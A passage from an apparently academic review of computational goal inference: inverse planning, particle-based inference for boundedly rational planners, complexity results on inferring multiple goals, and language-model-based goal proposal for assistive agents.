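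A bigger difficulty is that no single version fits all three experiments, and a theory that can switch versions to suit the data is easier to fit. Baker and colleagues respond by checking, without using the human ratings, which version makes the aliens' movements most probable. In each experiment, that version also matched people's ratings best, so observers may be inferring the kind of goal as well as the specific goal. An assistant would have to infer both too, or its designer would have to choose the kind of goal for it.

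### When the person is wrong about the world

The alien in the mazes, like the person in an assistance game, is assumed to see everything that matters. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) dropped this assumption in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In their example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. He can see a Korean food truck nearby, but walks past it to look behind a building, where he finds a Lebanese truck. He then goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food and expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though there is no Mexican truck in the scene.

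To reach this conclusion, the model treats the student as someone solving a POMDP. Write $d$ for his desires, $b_0$ and $b_1$ for his beliefs about the trucks before and after he looks, $p$ for what he sees, $s$ for the true situation and $a$ for what he does next. Then

$$P(b_0, b_1, d, p, s \mid a) \;\propto\; P(a \mid b_1, d)\; P(b_1 \mid p, b_0)\; P(p \mid s)\; P(b_0, d, s).$$

From right to left, the factors are the prior, what he can see from where he stands, how he revises his beliefs, and how he acts on them. An observer has to infer his desires and beliefs together, because the same walk could reflect a strong desire for a truck he thinks is probably absent or a mild preference for one he is sure is there.

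Sixteen participants rated desires and beliefs in 73 such scenarios. The model's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version in which the student always knows the truth scored 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs, and one in which walking carries no penalty scored 0.75 and 0.10. A formula based on the direction of movement, with ten weights fitted to people's ratings, did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but worse on desires (0.62). Its belief predictions fell mostly into two clumps, so even a crude model can achieve a high correlation. The 0.91 also slightly overstates the full model's accuracy, because the scenarios fell into seven types, and within a type the model's predictions had almost no relation to people's ratings of desire.

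A second experiment is more persuasive because it tested the model on judgments it was not designed to explain. Baker and colleagues hid three food carts from 176 participants, told them which food the walker preferred, and asked them to work out from his path where each cart was. The model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement formula. An assistant could use this kind of inference to learn about the world as well as the goal. For example, if someone turns back halfway down a corridor, the assistant could infer that the far end may be blocked.

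Planning is now harder because the observer needs a POMDP plan for each combination of desires and initial beliefs. To reduce computation, *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) instead scores each action by the estimated cost of the best plan from the state the person believes they are in.

### One plan for every goal

Even when the person has no false beliefs, the standard planning method, value iteration, sweeps repeatedly over every state until the estimated value of each state stops changing. It must do this separately for each goal, because an action that makes progress towards one may lead away from another. The first maze had at most 153 squares and nine actions, so each sweep took fewer than 1,400 small calculations, and three plans were enough. In the third experiment, any of about 136 squares could be the goal or the stop, which makes about 18,500 combinations,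 but the planner could use only 136 plans because a journey with a stop is two journeys joined together.

Larger tasks rarely allow such a shortcut. A task described by 100 yes/no facts has about $10^{30}$ states. A computer that handled a billion states a second would need roughly 30 trillion years for one sweep through them, and it would have to repeat the work for each goal. Most of that work would be unnecessary, because an observer only needs to know what the person would do in the states they actually reach.

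### A planner who stops early

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), cuts the cost by changing the model of the person. People rarely plan a whole task before they start. They think a few steps ahead, act, and think again. The modelled person does this as follows:

1. They draw a random search budget, which is the number of states they will consider before acting. In the main tests the average was 38.
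2. They search forwards from where they are. Each state $s$ has a score $f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g)$, the cost of getting there plus a rough guess at the remaining distance to the goal. The search favours low scores but picks its next state with probability proportional to $\exp(-f(s,g)/\tau)$, so it sometimes follows a poor lead. A larger τ makes this more common.
3. When they reach the goal or use up the budget, they follow the route to the last state they considered.
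4. They plan again when the route runs out or something unexpected happens.

The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, is a form of sequential Monte Carlo. It keeps a set of weighted hypotheses called particles, each consisting of a goal, a partial plan and the path that the plan has produced so far. When a new observation arrives, it updates them:

1. If a particle's plan already covers the current step, the algorithm reuses it. Otherwise it runs another short search.
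2. It multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of the observation, given where the particle's plan would have put the person.
3. If a few particles hold most of the weight, it drops light particles and copies heavy ones.
4. It can also revise particles, either by trying a goal close to the person's current position or by returning to the point where the predicted path went wrong and planning again from there. An acceptance test keeps these revisions consistent with Bayes' rule.

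Suppose there are three gems, red, blue and yellow, and ten particles for each, all starting with a weight of 1. The person takes a step that eight of the red particles, four of the blue and none of the yellow had predicted. If a correct prediction multiplies a particle's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one by 0.05, the total weights are 7.3, 3.9 and 0.5, so the probabilities become 62%, 33% and 4%. The yellow particles remain with low weights, so yellow's probability can rise again if the person turns round.

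Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the algorithm with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which runs value iteration for every goal and assumes a Boltzmann-rational person. Most of the puzzles had too many states to update them all, so this baseline updated a random sample of states. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the person's actions, and the average computing time per action.

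| Puzzle | Goals | States | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 67%, 2.6 seconds | 92%, 0.2 seconds |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | about $10^5$ | 74%, 0.9 seconds | 33%, 154 seconds |
| Block Words | 5 | about $10^5$ | 91%, 4.2 seconds | 56%, 64 seconds |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | about $10^{30}$ | 87%, 28 seconds | 5%, 1,069 seconds |

Value iteration did better on the tiny taxi problem, where it can cover every state. On the three-goal and twenty-goal puzzles in the lower rows, it did no better than guessing. When the researchers gave it in advance the states the person would visit, it beat the new algorithm on all four puzzles at this late stage, but no assistant could have that information while the person is still acting. An older technique, which finds an optimal plan to every goal at every step, was usually the most accurate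 but needed up to 30 times as much computation per step.

The test paths favoured the new algorithm somewhat. Some were optimal, and the rest came from the same replanning model that the algorithm assumes, with the same settings. On paths from five human volunteers, it still ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in Doors, Keys & Gems and 73% in Block Words. That fell to 43% on Block Words paths from a simulated person with a cruder estimate of the distance to the goal.

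### Reading a goal from a failure

People often most need help when their plans have gone wrong, and older models do badly in this case. In Doors, Keys & Gems, each key opens one door and then disappears. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes someone who uses a key on the first door to the red gem without collecting the other keys, and then gets stuck at a second door. Human observers recognise the goal as soon as the first door opens. A Boltzmann model that assumes complete plans treats opening that door as evidence against the red gem, because someone who wanted it and had planned properly would not have wasted the key. The model instead assigns more probability to the yellow gem, the only one still reachable.

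A short search easily explains the mistake. The modelled person judges progress by distance and ignores the doors, so unlocking the nearest door looks like a step towards the red gem. The search ends before the missing key becomes a problem. The mistake is therefore likely if the person wants the red gem, which makes it evidence for that goal.

Backtracking is a similar case. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, a person sets off with one key, then returns for a second key that is needed only for the blue gem. The new algorithm then infers that blue is the more likely goal, as people do. The Boltzmann model still gives yellow the higher probability, because under that model the return trip could be a series of random mistakes. Across ten such paths, some with mistakes and some without, the new algorithm's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with the judgements of eight people, compared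 with 0.51 for the Boltzmann model.

Eight people is a small sample, but Alanqary and colleagues found a similar result with 18 people and 16 paths, with a correlation of 0.87. They extended the model to allow for slips, such as dropping a block in the wrong place, and for muddled goals, such as stacking letters to spell "paer" instead of "pear". On paths that contained only slips, simpler models did slightly better than the full model. The researchers chose each model's settings to best match the same judgements they tested it on, although the full model kept its lead under most other settings.

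### Do people reason like this?

These experiments give good evidence that people's judgements resemble the output of inverse planning in small puzzles, but much weaker evidence that people carry out the calculation. In the food-truck study, Baker and colleagues claim only to describe the problem that people solve, and explicitly leave open which steps people use to solve it. An observer might, for example, guess the student's desires first and then work back to his beliefs, without considering every combination. The comparisons also mostly use averages, which can look smoothly Bayesian even if each participant uses a rougher method.

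In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), people guessed which word someone was spelling with blocks. A model that samples a few plausible words predicted their guesses better than exact Bayesian inference over hundreds of words. This suggests that people infer goals with far less computation than the exact model requires, which is encouraging for anyone building an assistant.

Most of these experiments compare the model's inferences with observers' judgments, but an assistant has to infer what the person actually wants. In the maze experiments, the researchers designed the aliens' paths, so there were no real goals to infer. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may expect others to behave rationally even in situations where they don't, in which case an assistant that matched human observers perfectly would share their mistakes. The test with five volunteers who solved the puzzles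 themselves is more relevant, but very small.

All of these puzzles also came with a short list of goals. Shorter searches reduce the computation needed for each plan, but not the number of goals to plan for, and inferring several goals that a person is pursuing at once can itself be NP-hard. In the speed tests, Sequential Inverse Plan Search used ten particles per goal. With twenty goals, that meant 200 particles and more than six minutes of computation before the first update. The same approach is infeasible for the $10^{400}$ possible buildings in Laidlaw and colleagues' game.

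## Is goal inference itself computationally easy?

In the mazes, the observer only had to compare three goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* notes that the computation needed for exact inverse planning grows in proportion to the number of goals, and that this number can grow very fast. In its example, nine to eleven lettered blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words. People also want several things at once, so an observer may have to consider every combination of goals.

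Mark Blokpoel, Johan Kwisthout, Iris van Rooij and others, mostly at Radboud University in the Netherlands, have studied how hard this makes goal inference. They assume the probability of each action is already known for each combination of goals, so their results cover the difficulty of weighing explanations but not of the planning needed to find those probabilities.

### Why the mazes were easy

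*How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, 2010) represents each maze model as a Bayesian network, a diagram with a node for each quantity and arrows that show direct dependencies between them. The alien's action depends on its position and goal, and its next position depends on its current position and action.

An observer can work through such a network one step at a time. If the goal is fixed, each step involves four quantities: the current position, the action, the next position and the goal. If the goal can change, each step involves both the current goal and the next one, which makes five. The version with stops adds a final goal, which makes six. Treewidth, a standard measure of a network's complexity, is at most the size of the largest such group minus one, so the bounds for the three models are 3, 4 and 5.

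Known algorithms find the most probable explanation in time that grows exponentially with the treewidth but only polynomially with the rest of the network. A longer path adds steps but doesn't make any step more complicated, so all three models are tractable. Blokpoel attributes this partly to the simplicity of the experiments. In all three models, the alien pursues only one goal at a time.

### Several goals at once

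Blokpoel's example is a mother who hears her son's stomach rumble and watches him search the kitchen. He rejects a sour apple, finds a candy bar and eats it. She concludes that he was hungry and wanted something sweet. He might have other goals too, such as checking how many bars are left, or pretending he didn't hear her ask him to clean his room.

We can keep the simple model by treating every combination of goals as a single goal, but thirty yes/no goals have more than a billion combinations. Blokpoel instead gives each goal its own node and lets an action depend on several of them. Finding the most probable combination of goals in this model is NP-hard.

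The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each containing up to three yes/no variables or their negations, and the problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. One of Blokpoel's examples is

$$(G_1 \lor \lnot G_2 \lor \lnot G_3) \land (G_3 \lor G_4 \lor \lnot G_5),$$

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The translation into goal inference works as follows:

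1. Each variable becomes a goal that the person either has or lacks, with equal probability.
2. Each clause becomes an action. The person takes it if their goals make the clause true, and otherwise does not.
3. The observer sees the person take every action.

The five goals have 32 combinations. Each clause rules out four of them, and no combination breaks both clauses, so 24 remain. These 24 are equally probable, and the other eight have probability zero. A method that finds a most probable combination therefore finds a solution to the formula if one exists. With 50 goals and many more clauses, there may be only one solution among about $10^{15}$ combinations.

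In this proof, the person's actions follow arbitrary logical rules and need not be a sensible way of achieving the goals. Like Fern and colleagues' PSPACE proof, this one leaves open how hard the problem is when the person acts sensibly.

### What has to stay small

A problem that is hard in general may be easy when some feature of it is small. Researchers call a problem fixed-parameter tractable for a feature $k$ if a program can solve it in at most $f(k) \cdot n^c$ steps, where $n$ is the size of the input and $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $k$. The function $f$ can grow arbitrarily fast. If a program takes $2^k n^2$ steps, for example, an input of size 1,000 takes 32 million steps when $k = 5$ and about $10^{18}$ when $k = 40$.

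Blokpoel's thesis reports that two conditions are each enough to make the inference tractable: few simultaneous goals, or a most probable combination with a high probability. The later journal article, Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2014), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, is more restrictive. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, give its results:

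| What stays small | Is goal inference tractable? |
|---|---|
| Observed actions, available actions and simultaneous goals | No |
| Observed actions, available actions and values per goal | No |
| Simultaneous goals and values per goal | Yes |
| Values per goal, and the gap between certainty and the probability of the best combination | Yes |

A goal's values are the forms it can take. For example, the son's hunger might have three values, big, medium and little. With $k$ goals of $g$ values each, there are $g^k$ combinations, so three yes/no goals have eight, but three goals with 1,000 values each have a billion. The exponent of $g$ grows with $k$, which the definition doesn't allow. This oversight in the thesis probably arose because its proofs take a small $g$ for granted. The proofs for a conference paper of the same title, by Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues, explicitly assume a fixed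 limit on the number of values.

Even a short sequence of actions can be hard to interpret. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2011), in *Intentional communication*, show this by translating a different problem into goal inference. The problem is to find a group of $k$ people in a social network who all know each other. The goals encode who is in the group, and each action checks one requirement, such as whether two of the members know each other. A group of ten requires only 54 actions, but a network of 1,000 people has about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ possible groups of ten.

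The condition that one combination of goals is highly probable clearly helps if that combination was already probable before the person acted. At most ten combinations can have a prior probability of 0.1 or more, and if the goals are independent, the observer can quickly list and check them. That would help an assistant recognise somebody's usual routine, but not an unusual request. A combination that becomes probable only after the observer has seen the actions may still be hard to find, just as the only solution to a difficult Sudoku is certain given the clues but may be hard to find. If a 3-SAT formula has exactly one solution, the matching combination of goals has probability 1 once the observer has seen the actions, yet theorists expect formulas of this kind to be hard as well.

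These results also suggest an experiment to test Blokpoel's prediction that people will infer goals quickly and accurately when there are few goals or one clear favourite, and slowly or with mistakes otherwise. Reichman, Lieder and colleagues (2018) tested a related idea in *The Computational Challenges of Pursuing Multiple Goals*, where people chose means to achieve several goals. This choice is easier to compute if the network linking means to goals resembles a tree, and in six experiments people also did better on such networks. This makes Blokpoel's prediction more plausible, although pursuing goals is a different task from inferring them.

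### What NP-hardness means after October 2026

NP-hardness alone has never established that a model needs exponential time, though cognitive scientists often describe NP-hard models this way. Zeppi and Blokpoel, for example, illustrate intractability with a method that takes $2^n$ steps and would need $4 \times 10^{17}$ years for an input of size 100. The usual justification for assuming exponential time was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that any method for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps in the worst case, where $n$ is the number of variables and $\delta$ is a positive constant.

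The exponential time hypothesis is false. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a refutation in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose running time has an exponent that eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $n$, along with a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean. Aaronson (2026) describes the running time of OpenAI's method as roughly $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$. A translation from 3-SAT to goal inference is therefore no longer a reason to think that goal inference takes exponential time.

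NP-hardness is still a reason to think that goal inference takes more than polynomial time, because the new running times grow faster than any polynomial and whether P equals NP remains open. The NP-hardness results in this section need only the assumption that P and NP differ. The result about groups of people who know each other shows that having few observations doesn't make goal inference easy, but it relies on the stronger assumption that no method can find such groups in $f(k) \cdot n^c$ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied this assumption, so its refutation removes that argument but doesn't show that such a method exists.

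The refutation makes no practical difference to an assistant. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates how large an input must be before OpenAI's method does better than trying every possibility. Even the faster version in the paper's appendix tries every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

### Does it help to approximate?

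People infer each other's goals, usually within seconds. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues concluded that NP-hard Bayesian models, including approximate ones, cannot describe how people think. Defenders of the models replied that the mind only approximates the Bayesian answer, perhaps by sampling a few possibilities or settling for a good enough explanation.

Blokpoel answers that approximation can be just as hard, and also argues that if people use an approximate method, then that method is the real model of what they do, and somebody has to describe it and show that it is fast. In *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, Kwisthout and van Rooij cite hardness proofs for several kinds of approximation, by Dagum and Luby, by Abdelbar and Hedetniemi, and by Kwisthout.

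A small change to the 3-SAT translation shows why even a rough estimate of a probability can be hard to compute. Suppose there are 20 ordinary goals, and add another goal, $X$, that would lead the person to take every action regardless of their other goals. Give $X$ a prior probability of $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion. The observer again sees every action. There are two cases:

- If the formula has a solution, at least one combination of ordinary goals also explains everything. Its prior probability is $2^{-20}$, about a million times that of $X$, so the probability of $X$ stays below one in a million.
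- If the formula has no solution, only $X$ can explain the actions, so its probability is 1.

A method that always estimated the probability of $X$ to within 0.49 could therefore determine whether the formula had a solution, so even an approximation this loose is NP-hard. The same construction works for any number of goals.

Kwisthout and van Rooij also point out that "approximate" can mean at least three things. An explanation could be almost as probable as the best one, closely resemble it, or be very likely to be the best one. These differences matter to an assistant. Suppose the mother assigns probability 0.40 to her son being hungry and wanting something sweet, and 0.39 to his counting the candy bars while avoiding his chores. The explanations are almost equally probable, but an assistant that acted on the wrong one would offer him the wrong help.

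They do not rule out approximation, but they ask anyone who relies on it to define the kind of approximation, name the features of the problem that stay small in real life, prove that the approximation is tractable when those features are small, and give evidence that they really are.

The algorithm in the worked example searches for the explanation that is best in the most possible worlds. A possible world is one way of filling in everything the observer neither sees nor needs to explain. The algorithm picks a world at random, finds the best explanation in it, and records a vote for that explanation. After many repetitions, it chooses the explanation with the most votes.

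Finding the best explanation in one world takes on the order of $c^{w} n$ steps, where $c$ is the largest number of values any variable can take, $w$ is the treewidth and $n$ is the number of variables. With 100 yes/no variables, that is about 3,200 steps for a treewidth of 5, but about $10^{17}$ for a treewidth of 50. The number of votes needed depends on how often the worlds agree. If one of two explanations is best in 90% of the worlds, three votes give the right answer 97% of the time. If it is best in only 51%, the same reliability takes about 9,000 votes. The number of votes can grow exponentially as more unseen variables make the margin smaller. The method is therefore tractable if variables have few values, the treewidth is low and the unseen details rarely change the answer.

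The proof is more convincing than the evidence that these conditions hold in everyday life. Kwisthout and van Rooij argue that human beliefs may have low treewidth because simpler networks are less likely to mistake chance patterns for real ones (overfitting). They know of no study that directly confirms that unseen details rarely matter, although some theoretical work suggests it.

The same standard applies to Sequential Inverse Plan Search, which did well on the twenty-goal puzzle. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that successes of this kind cannot extend to every input, so the puzzles must have some property that makes them easier. A designer who knew the property could check whether a new task had it.

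### When the person wants to be understood

People often act partly to communicate, so one might expect their goals to be easier to infer. Van Rooij and colleagues extended the analysis to this case. In their model, the sender has communicative goals (things to convey) and instrumental goals (things to get done). For example, a driver may want to tell another driver that his lights are off while also driving safely and staying on route. The receiver has to infer the most probable communicative goals. The sender has to choose actions that achieve the instrumental goals and lead the receiver to the right interpretation.

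Both tasks are NP-hard. The receiver's task becomes tractable if the sender has few instrumental goals and either has few communicative goals or sends a clear signal, meaning one whose most probable interpretation has a high probability. In the proof for few goals, the running time also depends on the number of values each goal can take, so that number has to be small too.

To calculate the probability of an interpretation, even of a clear signal, the receiver has to consider every combination of instrumental goals the sender might have, and thirty yes/no goals have more than a billion combinations. This difficulty disappears if the sender does nothing but communicate. An assistant may therefore find it easier to understand somebody who pauses to point at the cupboard than somebody who gestures at it while cooking.

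The sender's task is harder, because limiting both kinds of goals makes it tractable only if the message is also short. The method in the proof goes through every possible sequence of actions and simulates how the receiver would interpret each one. With four possible gestures at each step, there are 64 messages of length three, but more than a billion of length fifteen. A person can make the assistant's inference easier by choosing a clear signal, but has to do some of the computation to find one.

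The model leaves out some of the difficulty of real communication. In the model, both parties know which goals might be relevant and how actions depend on them, and the receiver sees every relevant action and event. Van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that finding out what is relevant may itself take a lot of computation, and that their tractability results depend heavily on the receiver seeing everything.

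### Can shared norms make people easier to read?

The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki suggests that people can tractably infer each other's mental states because their culture has made their behaviour more alike, and so more predictable, through imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms. This is his mindshaping hypothesis. Zeppi and Blokpoel compared the likely effects of these practices with the results for goal inference.

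Rituals may reduce the number of actions an observer has to interpret, and a shared culture may reduce the range of things people do, but goal inference remains hard even with few observations and few available actions. Habits and codified customs may lead people to pursue fewer goals at once, and teaching and norms can make it clearer what an action is for. These effects are more useful, but according to the journal results, they help only if each goal also has few possible values. Zeppi and Blokpoel found no mechanism in the mindshaping literature that would ensure this. Even if everyone shared the same goals, the shared list could still be very long.

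Some workplaces limit the number of possible goals. In a restaurant kitchen, a cook might prepare one or two dishes at a time from a menu of twelve, so an assistant would have at most 144 ordered pairs to consider. A home kitchen has no menu, so the assistant would need some other way to narrow down what the person might be making.

The building game that Laidlaw and colleagues studied doesn't obviously satisfy either set of conditions. If the whole building counts as one goal, that goal has more than $10^{400}$ possible values. If each grid position counts as a separate goal, each goal has few possible values, but there are many goals. With ten possible blocks at each position, for instance, it takes 400 positions to reach $10^{400}$ possible buildings.

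The inference could still be easy if the positions were independent and each action depended on only one of them, because an assistant could then infer each position separately, with 400 small calculations. But positions in a building depend on each other. For example, a row of wall blocks makes another wall block beside it more likely. If only nearby positions depended on each other, the treewidth might be low enough for exact inference, but in a symmetrical house, blocks on opposite sides of the grid also depend on each other.

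## How can goals be inferred when they cannot all be listed?

An assistant watching somebody cook at home has to think of possible dishes as well as compare them. Exact inverse planning avoids the need to think of them by comparing every possible goal. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* gives the cost of doing this when the modelled person plans with limited effort. If there are $G$ goals, the person takes up to $B$ search steps before each action, and the observer sees $T$ actions, the computation is on the order of

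$$G \times B \times T.$$

With 800 goals, 12 actions and 100 search steps per goal for each action, inference takes 960,000 search steps, which a laptop can manage. The number of steps grows linearly with the number of goals, but the number of goals can grow exponentially with the size of the scene, as it does with combinations of yes/no goals. Ten blocks with different letters can make about 2.6 million towers of three to eight blocks, and an eleventh block raises this to 8.7 million. If the towers must spell words, a dictionary cuts the list to a few hundred, but no comparable list exists for the goals people might have in a kitchen or on a building site.

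### Guess first, then check

An observer can consider only the goals that the scene brings to mind. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* suggests that people know which subgoals tend to go together. For example, somebody who has boiled a kettle may be about to make tea, and somebody who has put an N on top of a G may be spelling "song". Looking up a likely completion takes about the same time regardless of how many goals exist.

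The researchers built this idea into an algorithm for guessing which word a person is spelling with lettered blocks. It uses an n-gram model, which predicts each letter from the few before it. The algorithm first tries to complete the tower the person has just added to. If those letters don't look like part of a word, it tries to use the block underneath the one the person moved, in case they moved it to reach that block. Otherwise it picks another tower at random, favouring those that look like parts of words.

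Open-Ended Sequential Inverse Plan Search combines these guesses with the particle method that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues developed for short lists of goals. After each action, it does the following:

1. It proposes $N$ new goals from the current state and the latest action.
2. For each new goal, it simulates how a person with that goal would have planned from the beginning.
3. It gives each new goal the weight

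$$w = \frac{P(g, \pi_{1:t}, s_{0:t}, a_{1:t})}{Q(g \mid s_t, a_t)}.$$

The numerator combines the prior probability of the goal $g$ with how well the simulated plans $\pi_{1:t}$ explain the states and actions so far. The denominator is the probability of proposing $g$.

4. It extends the plans for the goals it already had and multiplies their weights by the probability of the latest action.
5. It draws $N$ goals at random from the combined set, favouring those with high weights, and merges any duplicates.

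Dividing by $Q$ corrects for the algorithm proposing some goals more often than others. Suppose "pink" and "link" are equally probable beforehand and explain the actions equally well, but the algorithm proposes "pink" 40% of the time and "link" 10%. Without the correction, "pink" would get four times as much weight as "link" on average. Dividing by 0.4 and 0.1 makes each "link" sample count four times as much as each "pink" sample, so the two words get equal weight on average.

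For example, suppose the person puts an I on top of an N and a K to spell "ink", and the algorithm proposes "pink". Next, the person puts a T on top of the P. Somebody who wanted "pink" would now have to take the T off again, so finishing the word takes three moves instead of one. With β = 1 and each move counted as 1, a person who wanted "pink" would be only $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, times as likely to cover the P as to put it on the I. The same move would make sense for somebody who wanted "link" if the T had been covering the L. After reweighting, "pink" has little weight and will probably disappear when the algorithm draws its next sample. Without this check, the algorithm would keep proposing "pink", because P is still a likely first letter for "-ink".

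This doesn't rule out "pink" for good. The algorithm can propose it again after any later action and evaluate it against everything the person has done so far. But a goal proposed late requires simulating all the earlier steps. With two samples, 100 search steps and 12 actions, the total is at most about 18,000 search steps, compared with 960,000 for all 800 words. Storing earlier calculations reduces the number further.

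### Guessing words from blocks

The researchers tested the algorithm on 100 people, each of whom watched 8 of 16 animated scenarios in a game called Block Words. At several pauses in each animation, participants typed in as many guesses as they liked about the word being spelled and could delete old ones. They knew only that the word was English and had three to eight letters. Depending on the scenario, the blocks could spell between 145 and 807 words.

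The researchers compared people's guesses with the results of the new algorithm, exact inference over every word, and the proposals alone. They measured overlap by dividing the probability that two distributions share by the total probability they cover together. For example, if people split their guesses evenly between "take" and "make", and a model splits its probability evenly between "take" and "fake", the overlap is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33.

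The new algorithm's average overlap with people was 0.34 to 0.35, depending on the number of samples, compared with 0.31 for exact inference and 0.30 to 0.32 for proposals alone. Two randomly chosen halves of the participants overlapped by only 0.44, so no model could be expected to get close to 1. The differences between the methods are small, and the researchers had tuned the settings to match the same people's guesses. But they had used exact inference when tuning the model of the person, which should have favoured exact inference if anything.

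The differences are more informative in the four of the sixteen scenarios designed to separate the models, where some obvious completions made no sense given the person's earlier moves. When a person spelling "stake" put an M on an F, participants realised that "make" and "fake" had become less likely than "take". The new algorithm and exact inference also made this adjustment, but the proposals alone did not. Overlap in these scenarios was 0.36 to 0.39 for the new algorithm and at most 0.34 for either alternative. This is good evidence that people check their guesses against the person's actions.

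Other scenarios started with misleading moves, which the researchers call garden paths. In one, a person spelling "mother" first seemed to be spelling "atom" or "custom". People kept favouring those words after the evidence began to count against them, and so did the new algorithm with two samples. With more samples, the algorithm tended to recover faster than people did. Exact inference spreads its probability more widely at the start, so the first few letters mislead it less easily.

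Averaged over the scenarios, the correct word received a low probability from people (0.14), exact inference (0.15) and the new algorithm (0.15 to 0.18), partly because many words still fit the early moves. An approximation can't apply Bayes' rule better than exact inference does, so the new algorithm probably scored slightly higher because the assumed prior or model of the person was slightly wrong, or because the sixteen chosen words happened to suit its proposals.

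In a separate timing test on a laptop, the results were as follows:

| Method | Samples | Seconds per action | Probability of true word | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | all words | 7.31 | 0.153 | 0 |
| New algorithm | 2 | 0.08 | 0.177 | 0.218 |
| New algorithm | 20 | 0.44 | 0.173 | 0.069 |
| Proposals alone | 20 | 0.001 | 0.147 | 0.052 |

With two samples, the new algorithm was about ninety times faster than exact inference and no less accurate on average. But a single run was very unreliable, and an assistant helping someone gets only one run. Using twenty samples made the results much more consistent and still took under half a second. A more careful planner raised the new algorithm's accuracy to 0.204, at 2.1 seconds per action, and raised exact inference's accuracy to 0.186, at 38 seconds per action.

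This is real progress in reducing the computation needed to consider many goals, but Block Words is only partly open-ended. A dictionary still defines the possible goals, even though the algorithm never goes through it during inference. With only a few hundred words, exact inference can also finish, which made the comparison possible. The n-gram model works because half a word is strong evidence about the rest of it. For cooking or programming, the proposals would have to draw on much broader knowledge.

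### Language models as a source of goals

A large language model can supply some of this broader knowledge, since its training text covers a vast range of things that people do. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses one in the Open-Universe Assistance Game, an extension of the assistance game that replaces the single fixed θ with a changing set of goals. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", then decide on a vanilla cake for twelve people, and later add that it must contain no dairy. The reward is the number of current goals that the state satisfies, and the transition rule covers how both the world and the set of goals change.

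Ma and colleagues say that exact inference in this game is intractable, and they claim no guarantees for their approximate method, GOOD. A language model reads the latest exchange, proposes sets of goals and removes those that no longer seem relevant. In one version, it then compares the sets in pairs and judges which is more likely given the conversation. Each set's score is its share of wins, so a set with six points for wins and two for losses scores 0.75. These scores rank the sets but are not posterior probabilities, because they don't come from Bayes' rule and needn't add up to 1.

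In tests on grocery shopping, household tasks and coding, at least one version of GOOD matched or outperformed systems that kept only the conversation or a summary of it. This is fairly weak evidence because the researchers tried several versions, and language models played the users and did most of the scoring.

GOOD learns only from what people say. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents BALI, a cooking assistant that combines speech with actions. Someone might ask for "a sweet, healthy breakfast" and then fetch oats and fruit. A language model lists dishes that fit both clues and scores each one. The robot then looks a few steps ahead and chooses actions that suit the plausible dishes. It can also ask a question if it is uncertain enough.

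Ghose and colleagues tested BALI on 967 simulated cooking sessions that averaged about 23 steps. The simulated person was making one of 30 dishes, and the robot either had the list of recipes or had to come up with possible dishes itself. The percentages in the selected results below are shares of time steps, and a wasted step is one the recipe didn't need.

| Method | Has the recipe list? | Top guess correct | Recipe in top three | Wasted steps |
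|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | No | 57% | 90% | 13.4 |
| Actions only | No | 50% | 87% | 11.8 |
| BALI, no questions | No | 58% | 98% | 4.9 |
| BALI, with questions | No | 75% | 99% | 4.1 |
| BALI, no questions | Yes | 63% | 89% | 1.9 |
| BALI, with questions | Yes | 64% | 90% | 1.6 |

Without questions, BALI's top guess was right about as often as GOOD's, but BALI wasted about a third as many steps. An assistant can therefore be useful without knowing the exact goal if it chooses actions that suit several likely goals. The comparison isn't entirely fair to GOOD, which wasn't designed to look ahead or to learn from the person's actions.

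Having the list more than halved the wasted steps. But the true recipe was less often among the top three guesses, possibly because a free-text guess such as "vegetable pasta" can match several recipes, while an entry on the list matches only one. The experiment doesn't test unusual goals. All 30 recipes were for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies or parfaits, which any language model would readily suggest. The simulated cooks also made no mistakes and never changed their minds.

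BALI is also much slower than the Block Words algorithm. In three trials with a real robot, it took 12 to 14 seconds per step on a powerful graphics card, even though it looked only two steps ahead. BALI avoids planning for every goal, but it calls a language model repeatedly, which also takes a lot of computation.

### Writing the model as well as the goals

Designers of inverse-planning systems usually also choose by hand which mental states to model. In the food-truck study, Baker and colleagues had to include the student's beliefs as well as his desires, while the first maze model needed only a goal. An assistant that works in many settings would have to make this choice itself.

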